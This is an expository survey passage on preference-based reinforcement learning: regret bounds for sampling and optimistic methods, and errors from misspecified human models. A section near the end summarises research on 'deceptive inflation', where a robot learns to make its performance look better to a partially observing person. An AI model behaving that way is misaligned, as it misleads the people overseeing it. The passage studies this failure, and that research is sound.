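- In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided its position and velocity into ten levels each, gave it three actions, and charged it 1 for every step up to a maximum of 500.

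A program produced the answers by comparing total rewards, with four levels of logistic noise and one of linear noise. DPS received only the answers and the transitions.

DPS did significantly better than one baseline, Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), which also learns from preferences but explores by taking uniformly random actions some of the time. The other baseline, posterior sampling reinforcement learning (PSRL), receives the true reward at every step, so its performance is the best that could be expected of a preference learner. DPS was competitive with PSRL despite receiving only one bit for each pair of trajectories.

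Modeling rewards with Gaussian processes, which are more flexible than linear regression, often gave the best performance, although the regret proof doesn't cover them. Most versions did better on RiverSwim with slightly noisy answers than with nearly error-free ones. The researchers think this is because error-free answers make it harder to escape the small reward.

DPS worked when the simulated person's answers followed a logistic link, which is encouraging because its proof assumes a linear one. But the simulated person always judged trajectories by total reward, so the experiments did not test the assumption that rewards add up. All three problems are also small enough to list every state.

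### Dueling RL: keep the plausible policies, compare the most uncertain pair

Pacchiano and colleagues drop several of these restrictions. They model the answers with the logistic curve, their trajectory features need not be sums over steps, and their regret bounds hold after any finite number of rounds. Their algorithm, LPbRL, repeats the same three steps as Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair, but with policies in place of options. It fits the weights w, keeps every policy that could still be optimal, and compares the two remaining policies whose difference in average features is most uncertain.

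Let φ(π) be the average features of the trajectories that policy π produces, and let w be the fitted reward weights. When the dynamics are known, π remains a candidate if, for every other policy π′, the estimated difference in reward w·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) plus an allowance for uncertainty is at least zero. The allowance comes from a confidence set, an ellipsoid around w that contains the true weights with high probability.

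The uncertainty of a difference z is again √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V sums past differences as M does in DPS. The algorithm needs two such matrices. One uses the features of the trajectories that Alice saw, since those determine how accurate the weights are. The other uses the policies' average features, since those determine regret. Much of the proof shows that the two matrices stay close.

Suppose Alice has compared only the dirt path with the corner of the lawn, and V equals the matrix M from that first update. The allowance is still large, so all four routes could be optimal.

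| Pair of routes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Dirt path and corner | 0.82 |
| Dirt path and lava | 1.29 |
| Corner and lava | 1.29 |
| Corner and full lawn | 3.27 |
| Full lawn and lava | 3.87 |
| Dirt path and full lawn | 4.08 |

The algorithm picks the dirt path and the full lawn, which differ by five cells of each terrain. This pair is less informative than it looks, because Alice prefers the dirt path 99.3% of the time, and near-certain answers reveal little about the size of the reward gap. Fisher information, a standard measure of what an answer is expected to reveal, multiplies the squared length of the feature difference by the slope σ′ of the link function. By this measure, compared against the dirt path, the full lawn scores 50/150 ≈ 0.33, the corner scores 2/5.1 ≈ 0.39, and the lava route scores only 0.0001. The matrix V omits the slope, which amounts to assuming that every answer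 falls on the steep part of the curve. The proof compensates by multiplying the whole confidence radius by κ.

With known dynamics, the theorem gives regret of order κd√T after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the weights and features. The number of states and actions doesn't appear. With unknown dynamics, the algorithm adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. The regret is then of order

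κd√T + H^(3/2)√(SAdTH) + HS√(AdTH),

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. (The paper's abstract writes both bounds differently, without κ.) With three features, 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, each of the two new terms is about 1,200√T. The first is 66,000√T with the κ of 22,000 from Alice's four routes. On paper, at least, the dynamics cost much less to learn than the rewards, as Novoseller's group expected.

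### Why the most uncertain pair is hard to find

With four routes, finding the most uncertain pair takes six calculations. In general, the algorithm has to search over all policies, including those that depend on everything the robot has done so far, because a trajectory's features need not be a sum over its steps. The number of these policies grows faster than exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

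The problem remains even if the features are restricted to sums over steps. Ordinary planning methods are fast because the total reward is a sum of each step's reward, which lets the planner work backwards one step at a time. Uncertainty doesn't add up over steps in this way. At the start, when V is the identity matrix, a difference of one dirt cell has an uncertainty of 1, and so does a difference of one grass cell, but the two together have an uncertainty of √2, not 2. The uncertainty that one cell adds therefore depends on the rest of its route and on the other route.

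*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) explains geometrically why maximising uncertainty is hard. If we describe each policy by how often it visits each state and action, the uncertainty is a convex, bowl-shaped function of those visit frequencies. Minimising such a function is easy, but its maximum lies at a corner of the region of possible frequencies, and there can be exponentially many corners. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Earlier work had shown that uncertainty bonuses of this kind are intractable even with a finite table of states and known dynamics.

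### Random noise in place of the bonus

A random draw avoids this search because once the robot has drawn a set of weights, it has an ordinary reward function and can plan with ordinary methods. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) uses this to get both a finite-time regret bound and a practical running time. Its first algorithm, PR-LSVI, covers linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action. Problems with a finite table of states are a special case.

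In each round, PR-LSVI fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have left uncertain. It then works backwards through the steps, estimating the value of each action and adding noise to these estimates too, which encourages exploration of poorly known transitions. Where the robot has very little data, the value estimates could become far too large, so the algorithm replaces them with the highest possible value. With Bradley–Terry answers and finitely many actions, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

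The opponent in each round is the policy from the round before. The opponents' total regret is almost the same as that of the new policies, because both are the same series shifted by one round. Wu and Sun also see a practical advantage over the method of Christiano's team, which compared clips from a single current policy. As that policy becomes more predictable, the two clips may look almost alike.

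Under PR-LSVI, the robot computes how much the return gap between two trajectories would differ, on average, between two sets of weights drawn from its current posterior. It asks the person to compare the trajectories only if this average difference exceeds a threshold ε. After Alice's first answer in the example above, with noise of standard size, the average difference is 0.92 for the dirt path and the corner, and 1.46 for the dirt path and the lava route. With a threshold of 1, the robot would ask about the lava route but wouldn't repeat the question about the corner.

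A lower threshold means more questions and less regret. If ε = T^(−b) for some b between 0 and ½, regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of questions as T^(2b), ignoring other factors. Over 10,000 rounds the formulas give:

| b | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1,000 | 100 |
| ½ | 100 | 10,000 |

These numbers show only how the two quantities trade off, because the full bounds multiply them by large powers of the number of features. The trade-off can't be improved. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues showing that any method that guarantees regret of order T^(1−b) needs about T^(2b) questions on some problem.

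Their second algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), is closer to DPS. It draws one model of the dynamics and one reward from the posterior, finds the best policy for them, and again compares the new policy with the previous one. It allows nonlinear models and a general link function, and its bound on Bayesian regret holds at finite times. The difficult step is computing the posterior, which practical systems approximate by bootstrapping: they train several models on resampled data and pick one at random.

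PbTS also allows trajectory rewards that aren't sums of per-step rewards, but nobody knows how to plan efficiently for them, even with a small table of states. Randomisation removes the search for an uncertain pair of trajectories, but it still relies on additive rewards to make planning easy.

### Batches and experimental design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extend the approach beyond linear MDPs by using any reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for a given reward to do the planning. Their basic method fits the weights, draws a noisy version of them, trains a policy on that version and compares it with the previous policy. Its regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound from Wu and Sun is d³√(κT), with further factors that depend on trajectory length.

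An optimistic method limits its regret by planning in every round with an estimate at least as favourable as the truth. A random draw is that favourable only some of the time. Making the draws wider by a factor of about √d raises the chance to at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%, in every round, which is enough for the proof. The same factor then appears in the regret.

One variant ignores performance during learning. It draws its weights around zero instead of around the current estimate, so the robot explores widely and often behaves badly. After about κd³/ε² rounds, it returns a policy within ε of the best. The variant suits a robot that practises in a simulator before Alice uses it.

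Asking Alice a question after every pair of runs would be tiresome, and many of the questions would be nearly redundant. The improved version, LRPO-OD, therefore collects a batch of trajectory pairs before asking any questions. It measures progress by the determinant of V, which grows as the data cover more directions. The batch closes when its pairs would raise the determinant by a set factor. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, and one or more people can answer all the questions in a batch at once.

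Before asking Alice about the pairs, the algorithm chooses among them by D-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that selects data to maximize the determinant. Finding the best selection exactly is too slow, so the algorithm adds one pair at a time, always the one that increases the determinant most. It stops once the determinant reaches the value it would have if Alice were asked about every pair. If the most useful pairs bring the determinant to that value early, Alice answers fewer questions, and the regret bound worsens only by a constant factor.

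Because the determinant comes from the same kind of matrix as in Dueling RL, the design has the same weakness. Starting from no data, comparing the dirt path with the full lawn raises the determinant from 1 to 51, while comparing it with the corner raises it only to 3. The design therefore selects the lawn comparison first, although the corner is slightly more informative. A matrix that accounted for the slope of the link function would correct this. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues discuss that option but keep the simpler matrix because updating it takes less computation. They add that the better matrix removes a √κ from the confidence set, but that the √κ reappears in the regret bound.

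They tested the methods on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They ran each method ten times, and a program answered the comparisons using the task's true reward. The basic method made at most 150 comparisons, five in each of 30 rounds. All the preference methods performed about as well as standard training on the true reward, which used 4,915,200 reward readings. LRPO-OD performed best and used significantly fewer comparisons than the others.

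The two totals count different things, however. A simulator provides reward readings automatically, and the preference methods also needed a lot of simulated practice, with 30 training steps in each round. Cartpole is an easy task, and the researchers list the lack of harder tasks and real human answers as a limitation.

### UBP2: optimism about every model at once

A newer optimistic method makes the calculation manageable by attaching the bonus to individual steps. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several neural networks for each of three jobs: predicting the reward, predicting the next state, and predicting the value of what lies beyond the planning horizon. Where the networks for a job disagree, the robot is uncertain. The planner imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each by

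predicted reward + bonus for uncertain reward + bonus for uncertain dynamics,

summed over the steps, plus the predicted value at the end with a bonus of its own. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The system adjusts the weights on the bonuses as it learns. Because the bonuses add up over steps, a standard planner can handle them, whereas Dueling RL has to measure the uncertainty of a whole difference between policies.

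UBP2 uses the same optimism to choose its questions. It searches all the behaviour it has stored for pairs of clips that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty about the reward. Once it has asked all the questions it is allowed, it stops planning this way and follows a learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer or using a hammer, with simulated answers and 5 to 15 runs per task. Its success rate, averaged over training and all the tasks, was 76.1%. Two earlier preference-based methods, MRN and RUNE, reached 61.6% and 60.8%, and a version of UBP2 with all the optimistic parts removed reached 62.6%. The gain over that version ranged from almost nothing on unlocking a door to 35 percentage points on a task called Sweep Into.

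The researchers then removed one part at a time, with five runs per task.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of questions | 69.3% |

Uncertainty about the reward mattered a good deal for choosing questions but hardly at all for planning. Without the reward bonus, success at opening a door rose from 70.7% to 84.5%, though there were too few runs for results on single tasks to be reliable. Ignoring uncertainty about the dynamics lowered performance, which suggests that learning the dynamics is a larger part of the problem for a robot arm than in the small tabular environments DPS was designed for.

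UBP2 has a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but the bound requires strong assumptions. The true dynamics and reward must be smooth in a specific sense, the models' uncertainty estimates must be accurate, the planner must find the best plan, and the total error in the value estimates must also grow slowly. The proof treats the models as Gaussian processes, while the actual system uses neural networks. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the role of preference learning in the guarantee could be more explicit. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating how many answers a person would have to give.

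### Sampling and optimism compared

| Method | Approach | Planning work | Leading term of the regret bound | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | Sampling | Two ordinary planning problems per round | S√(2AT log A) over T steps, in the limit | Three small simulated problems |
| Dueling RL | Optimism | Search over pairs of policies | κd√T, known dynamics | None |
| PR-LSVI | Sampling | One backward pass per round | d³√(κT), times factors for trajectory length | None |
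| LRPO-OD | Sampling, with designed questions | One policy to train per round, plus one per batch | √(κd³T) | Cartpole |
| UBP2 | Optimism, step by step | Many imagined short plans at every step | Sublinear, under strong assumptions | Ten robot-arm tasks |

Posterior sampling is clearly easier to compute than the kind of optimism in Dueling RL, because it turns each round into a problem that existing algorithms already solve. Step-by-step bonuses narrow that advantage by adding up the uncertainty at each step, but these uncertainties can partly cancel, so the total may overstate how uncertain a trajectory's return is.

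Sampling adds a factor of √d to the regret bound, yet its bound of √(κd³T) is smaller than the optimistic method's κd√T whenever κ is larger than d. With Alice's three features and κ of 22,000, average regret per round falls to 1 after about 600,000 rounds under the sampling bound and about 4 billion under the optimistic one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of this difference comes from the sharper confidence set that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use for the weights, which replaces κ with √κ. An optimistic method could use the same set. Both numbers are far more comparisons than any person could answer, while the Cartpole test needed at most 150.

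The experiments don't settle whether posterior sampling or optimism learns faster. The tests of DPS included no optimistic preference learner, the Cartpole study compared versions of its own method with training on the true reward, and the UBP2 study included no method based on posterior sampling. In all three, a program chose between the trajectories, using the same kind of total reward that the learner assumed.

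## Wrong assumptions about the person or the reward

When a program generates the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, a robot that assumes this formula has the right model of how the answers are produced. A real person may care about something the robot has no feature for, press the wrong button, judge a clip by what it is likely to lead to, or miss part of what happened. The robot's model is then misspecified, meaning that none of the possibilities it allows is the true one.

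### What a misspecified fit converges to

With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood still settles on an answer. For a given pair of trajectories, let p be the actual chance that Alice prefers the first, and q the chance that the model predicts with weights w. The average loss per answer, which is minus the log-likelihood, is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy H(p), measures how unpredictable Alice's answers are and doesn't depend on w. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her answer rates and the model's. The fit therefore converges to the weights with the smallest average divergence, where each pair counts in proportion to how often Alice sees it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) splits the loss in a similar way for demonstrations.

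More answers make the robot more confident in these weights without making the weights more correct. Worst-case planning can't help once the posterior has concentrated on them.

Which wrong answer the robot reaches depends on the pairs. Let x₁ be the number of dirt cells that a route saves against some standard route, and x₂ the number of grass cells it crosses. Alice's weights of −1 for dirt and −2 for grass make the return x₁ − 2x₂, up to a constant. The robot has no grass sensor, so it models the return as w·x₁. In the pairs it shows her, the difference in x₂ is always ρ times the difference in x₁. Two routes that differ by Δ in x₁ then have a true gap of Δ − 2ρΔ, and the fit converges to

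w = 1 − 2ρ.

If the shortcuts cross 2 grass cells for every 10 dirt cells they save, ρ is 0.2 and the fitted weight is 0.6. If they cross 8 grass cells, ρ is 0.8 and the fitted weight is −0.6. The second robot concludes that Alice likes dirt, and would take longer routes even on a map with no grass. Testing either robot on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal its error, because its model predicts Alice's answer rates exactly.

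Varying ρ across pairs can expose the error. Suppose the shorter route saves one dirt cell in every pair, and ρ is 0.2 in three quarters of the pairs and 0.8 in the rest. The fitted weight is now 0.29, and the model predicts that Alice picks the shorter route 57% of the time in every pair. She actually picks it 65% of the time when ρ = 0.2 and 35% when ρ = 0.8, so checking the predictions separately for each value of ρ would reveal the mismatch.

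Omitting a feature distorts the fitted weights even when that feature is uncorrelated with the others. If one route saves a dirt cell and the routes also differ by one grass cell, equally often in either direction, the true reward gap is either 3 or −1. On average, Alice picks the dirt-saving route 61% of the time. Because the robot treats her reaction to the grass as noise, it fits a weight of 0.45 instead of 1.

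### Missing and spurious features

Giving the robot more features creates the opposite risk of relying on a feature that merely accompanies what the person wants. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They made 324 trajectories for each task by mixing random actions into a good policy. A program then compared all 52,326 pairs and always chose the trajectory with the higher true return. A neural network learned the reward from these choices.

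| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The success rates are averages over three training runs. In each task, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the problem was the reward, not the policy training.

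The reaching arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the spinning was far faster than any movement in the data. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving forward and getting closer to the mouth are the same thing. The network rewarded moving forward, so the robot pushed the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning, and relates it to the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

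Removing the features that don't affect the true reward helped greatly in the reaching task, where performance fell almost linearly as the number of irrelevant features rose. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there, the signed distance to the mouth, does affect the true reward. Removing irrelevant features also requires someone to know which ones they are.

Removing a relevant feature is worse. Tien and colleagues tested a version of the feeding task in which a reward learned from all the relevant features led to 97% success. When they hid the information about the food from the reward network, success fell to 4%, and the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy without that information still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot therefore did not need to track the food to feed the patient, but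 the reward network needed the information to learn from comparisons that the food mattered.

In the scratching task, the network had all the positions and forces it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, but it didn't combine them correctly, even when it was larger or had more data. Adding a feature that recorded a successful scratch improved performance drastically. A designer has to think of such a feature, which brings back some of the work that comparisons were meant to save.

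Two more general remedies failed. Penalising the policy for leaving the range of states and actions in the comparison data made performance worse, because the policy exploited errors in the penalty too. In a preliminary test, the researchers repeated the cycle of collecting new comparisons, refitting the reward and retraining the policy 50 times. The reward predicted the answers well but the policies still did badly, although similar cycles had helped Christiano's team. On HalfCheetah, however, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets gave a roughly correct reward.

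### The wrong link function or noise level

A robot can have the right features and still be wrong about how often Alice errs. Suppose she knows which route is better but presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the routes are. A standard Bradley–Terry fit converts her 90% accuracy into a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, for any pair she compares.

| Routes that Alice compares | Fitted extra cost of a grass cell over a dirt cell |
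|---|---|
| Dirt path and corner of the lawn, one cell apart | 2.2 |
| Dirt path and full lawn, five cells apart | 0.44 |
| An equal mix of the two | 0.59 |

The true extra cost is 1. Alice is the same in every row, so whether the robot overestimates or underestimates her dislike of grass depends only on the choice of pairs.

Random errors in Alice's answers also limit how bad an outcome can appear. If one answer in ten is a coin flip, as Christiano's team assumed, Alice picks dirt over lava at most 95% of the time. A reward model fitted without accounting for these errors estimates the reward gap as ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, whether lava is 10 or 30 worse than dirt. If the robot has a one in ten chance of slipping at the lava's edge, it calculates an expected loss of 0.29 and refuses a detour that lowers its reward by 2, even if lava is 30 worse and the true expected loss is 3.

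Including the error rate in the model removes this bias but makes large gaps even harder to tell apart. The assumed rate can also be wrong. If Alice is more careful than the model assumes and picks the dirt 99% of the time, no finite gap fits, because the model can't predict a rate above 95%.

Tien and colleagues made the answers imperfect in four ways: they added Bradley–Terry noise, gave less weight to early rewards than to later ones, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and reversed one answer in ten. Noise sharply reduced the performance of the resulting policies, while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. With Bradley–Terry noise and with skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers.

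The Bradley–Terry result is the most informative, because the learner failed even though its model of the noise was exactly right and fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong. The noise seems to have made it harder to separate the features that matter from those correlated with them, so a correct link function is not enough when features are correlated and data are limited.

### When people judge a clip by its regret

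The Bradley–Terry formula in the training loop takes a clip's partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it, as the thing Alice judges. The alternative from Knox and colleagues, that people judge how far a clip departs from the best available behaviour, replaces this sum with the clip's regret. The regret of taking action a in state s is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the best average return available from s, and Q*(s, a) is the average return from taking a and then acting as well as possible. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the chance that Alice prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)).

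If the robot is on a path, four dirt cells from the target, two steps towards the target and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The usual model therefore predicts that Alice is equally likely to prefer either clip. The steps towards the target have no regret, but the steps away leave the robot six cells from the target and lower the best possible total from −4 to −8, a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of the time Alice prefers the clip that moves towards the target.

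If the robot assumes her answers compare partial returns, the result depends on what its reward can represent. If the reward can depend on direction, the robot learns the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, up to a constant. When each action has only one possible outcome, the optimal advantage equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with V* as the potential, so it has the same best policy as the true reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of mistaking this advantage for reward.

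A robot can learn the wrong reward if it assumes that reward depends only on terrain. Suppose Alice compares a clip that crosses two grass cells towards the target with one that crosses two dirt cells away from it. The grass clip has a regret of 2 and the dirt clip a regret of 4, so she picks the grass clip 88% of the time. The robot concludes that a grass cell is better than a dirt cell by 1, when it is worse by 1. This happens because the robot's reward omits progress towards the target, which always comes with grass in these pairs.

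Knox's team tested the two models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who had first learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the van's destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and slightly negative for each move. After dropping participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 54% for the answers people gave, so regret fits better but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

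In reward learning with 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always reached them. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without that data.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best available behaviour, which is doubtful where they lack expertise. Fitting the model also requires V* and Q* for every candidate reward, and computing these means solving a planning problem each time. Knox's team avoided this by combining precomputed results from a fixed set of policies, but their main method covers only linear rewards.

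#### Changing how people answer

A different remedy keeps the model and changes the person's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of delivery game and tried three ways to bring answers closer to a chosen model:

- Showing each clip's partial return or regret moved answers significantly towards that model. It requires knowing the true reward already, so it serves only as a proof of concept.
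- Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. Regret training led to better learned rewards, but partial-return training led to comparatively poor ones, even though the answers fitted the partial-return model better.
- Rewording the question had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting.

Training would be most useful if it transferred to new tasks. In a second game with different rewards, people trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and participants trained on it reported more trouble concentrating.

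Showing whole runs instead of clips needs no training. If two runs start in the same state, both reach an end and the outcome of every action is certain, regret and partial return predict the same answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole runs for this reason. The person has to watch more for each answer, and the robot has to spread the credit over more steps. The paper's simulated answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so its experiments don't test how much showing whole runs helps with real people.

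#### Regret in language models

For language models, the choice between partial return and regret matters mainly when people or programs judge an unfinished chain of reasoning. Kim and colleagues argue that a reader judges a partial solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They point out that some systems label a reasoning step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. These systems then treat the label as an immediate reward, although it depends on later steps.

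Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), compares the value of the best policy with the value of taking the step and then continuing with the policy that produced the text. Knox's version instead assumes that the best policy takes over after the step. Under a KL penalty, RePO's regret reduces to a formula in the policies' probabilities, so RePO can train the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. These gains show that RePO is useful for training, but they are only indirect evidence about how people judge unfinished reasoning.

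### Several people treated as one

Most training sets pool answers from many people and fit a single reward to all of them. Four neighbours share the robot. Three of them gain 1 when it cuts across the lawn, and the fourth, who has hay fever, loses 10 because of the pollen it brings back. Each answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The three pick the lawn 73% of the time and the fourth almost never does, so 55% of the pooled answers favour the lawn. The fitted reward is therefore 0.19 higher for crossing the lawn than for avoiding it, even though the four lose 1.75 on average when the robot crosses.

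If the fourth neighbour's loss were 100, the fitted gap would still be 0.19. One person's answers can't fall below 0%, so beyond a certain point a stronger objection has no further effect on the fit.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but doesn't appear in the data, such as who is answering or whether Alice was in a hurry that day. The paper connects the fitted ranking to the Borda count, which is consistent with the dueling bandit example in which a fitted reward put the Borda winner first.

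The proposed remedy is to learn a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of one number. A wide distribution for the lawn would indicate that people disagree about it, and a cautious planner could then avoid the lawn. But one mildly undecided person would also produce the pooled 55%, so the robot has to infer the spread from other comparisons or from assumptions about the distribution's shape.

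Recording who gave each answer is more direct. The robot can then fit separate weights for each neighbour and find that one objects strongly. If the neighbours answer equally often, however, it has only a quarter of the data for each, and the one neighbour objects so consistently that the size of the objection remains unclear. Someone must also decide how to weigh a loss to one neighbour against a gain to another, since their comparisons don't put the two on a common scale.

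### People who see only part of the run

The person giving the answers may also have less information than the robot. *When Your AIs Deceive You* models a person who sees only part of each run and judges it by the return they expect given what they saw.

Alice watches through a camera that doesn't cover two cells behind a shed. The route past the shed has 3 dirt cells in view and 2 grass cells out of view, for a true return of −7. The dirt path's return is −6. If Alice assumes that the hidden cells are dirt, she values the shed route at −5 and picks it 73% of the time, compared with 27% if she could see every cell. A robot that knows which cells are hidden, but treats her answers as if she had seen them all, learns that grass behind the shed is no worse than dirt. It would learn the same about lava there. The paper calls the resulting behaviour deceptive inflation, because the robot's performance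 looks better than it is.

A suspicious Alice causes a different problem. If she thinks each hidden cell has a one in ten chance of being lava and is otherwise dirt, she values each one at −2. When the cells are in fact dirt, the shed route's true return is −5, but she values it at −7 and usually picks the longer path. The robot learns to accept a lower return to stay in view, which the paper calls overjustification.

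If the robot knows what the camera covers and what Alice assumes about the rest, it can correct for both. It then treats her answer about the shed route as a judgment of five dirt cells, which removes the false evidence about hidden grass but adds no new evidence about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* finds that such a correction is sometimes enough to recover the returns up to a constant, but that in other cases the ambiguity remains. The correction also relies on a model of Alice's beliefs, and that model may be wrong. More cameras would avoid this problem, but Alice would have more to watch before each answer.

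### How much damage a small error can do

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, in learning from demonstrations, it does in some cases but can lead to a large error in others.

The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like and whose most likely actions are the demonstrated ones, but whose reward the robot infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

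In the proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. For example, suppose the person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ represents which end they favour. A person with θ near 0 behaves as the model predicts, except that they greatly overvalue a narrow range of numbers around one point near 1. The range can be so narrow that it hardly changes their overall behaviour. If the single demonstration falls inside it, the robot infers that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the overvalued range has to be exactly where the data are.

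Their optimistic theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model,

where the right-hand average covers the states that the person visits. Because the error is squared, guaranteeing half the error takes a quarter of the divergence.

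Roughly, the assumption rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Such actions can occur in quite simple problems, like Hong and colleagues' nine-cell grid, where moving up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

In simulations, a demonstrator on a grid with lava underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engines or were still learning. Another test used a model of human play based on the games of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to the demonstrator's actual behaviour. However, each test had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little opportunity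 to substitute one feature for another.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons. For a fixed list of pairs, each compared many times, a quirk can't fall between the data points, so a small divergence changes the fitted reward only slightly, unless near-certain answers make the likelihood nearly flat. The first three rows of the table use the earlier example without a grass sensor, for pairs in which one route saves one dirt cell. In the last row, Alice mistakenly chooses the lava in one of every 200 answers about dirt and lava.

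| Error in the model | Rate predicted from the true weights | Alice's actual rate | Divergence | Squared error in the fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grass sensor, ρ = 0.05 | 73.1% | 71.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| No grass sensor, ρ = 0.2 | 73.1% | 64.6% | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| No grass sensor, ρ = 0.8 | 73.1% | 35.4% | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| Stray clicks about lava | 99.995% | 99.5% | 0.019 | 22 |

In the first three rows, the squared error is 8 to 10 times the divergence, as the optimistic theorem would suggest. The stray clicks, which an occasional slip of the finger can produce without any adversary, have about the same divergence as the second row but nearly 140 times the squared error. They shrink the lava gap from 10 to 5.3.

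Correlated features flatten the likelihood too. When two features always move together in the data, shifting weight from one to the other changes no prediction, so c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the data single out one reward. The failures that Tien's team found arose largely where that assumption nearly fails, as with the spoon that almost always approached from the front, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues also bound only the error in the reward, because in some environments a small difference between two rewards leads to a large difference in how well the resulting policies perform.

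## How an error in the learned reward becomes bad behaviour

How much harm a reward error does depends on where the error is and whether the robot goes there. Overrating lava is harmless if no available route leads to it, but if one does, an error on a single cell can determine the robot's entire route.

### A bound on the regret

Write J(π) for the average true return of policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average learned return. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. The regret of π̂ then splits into three parts:

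J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ average error on the trajectories of π* + average error on the trajectories of π̂.

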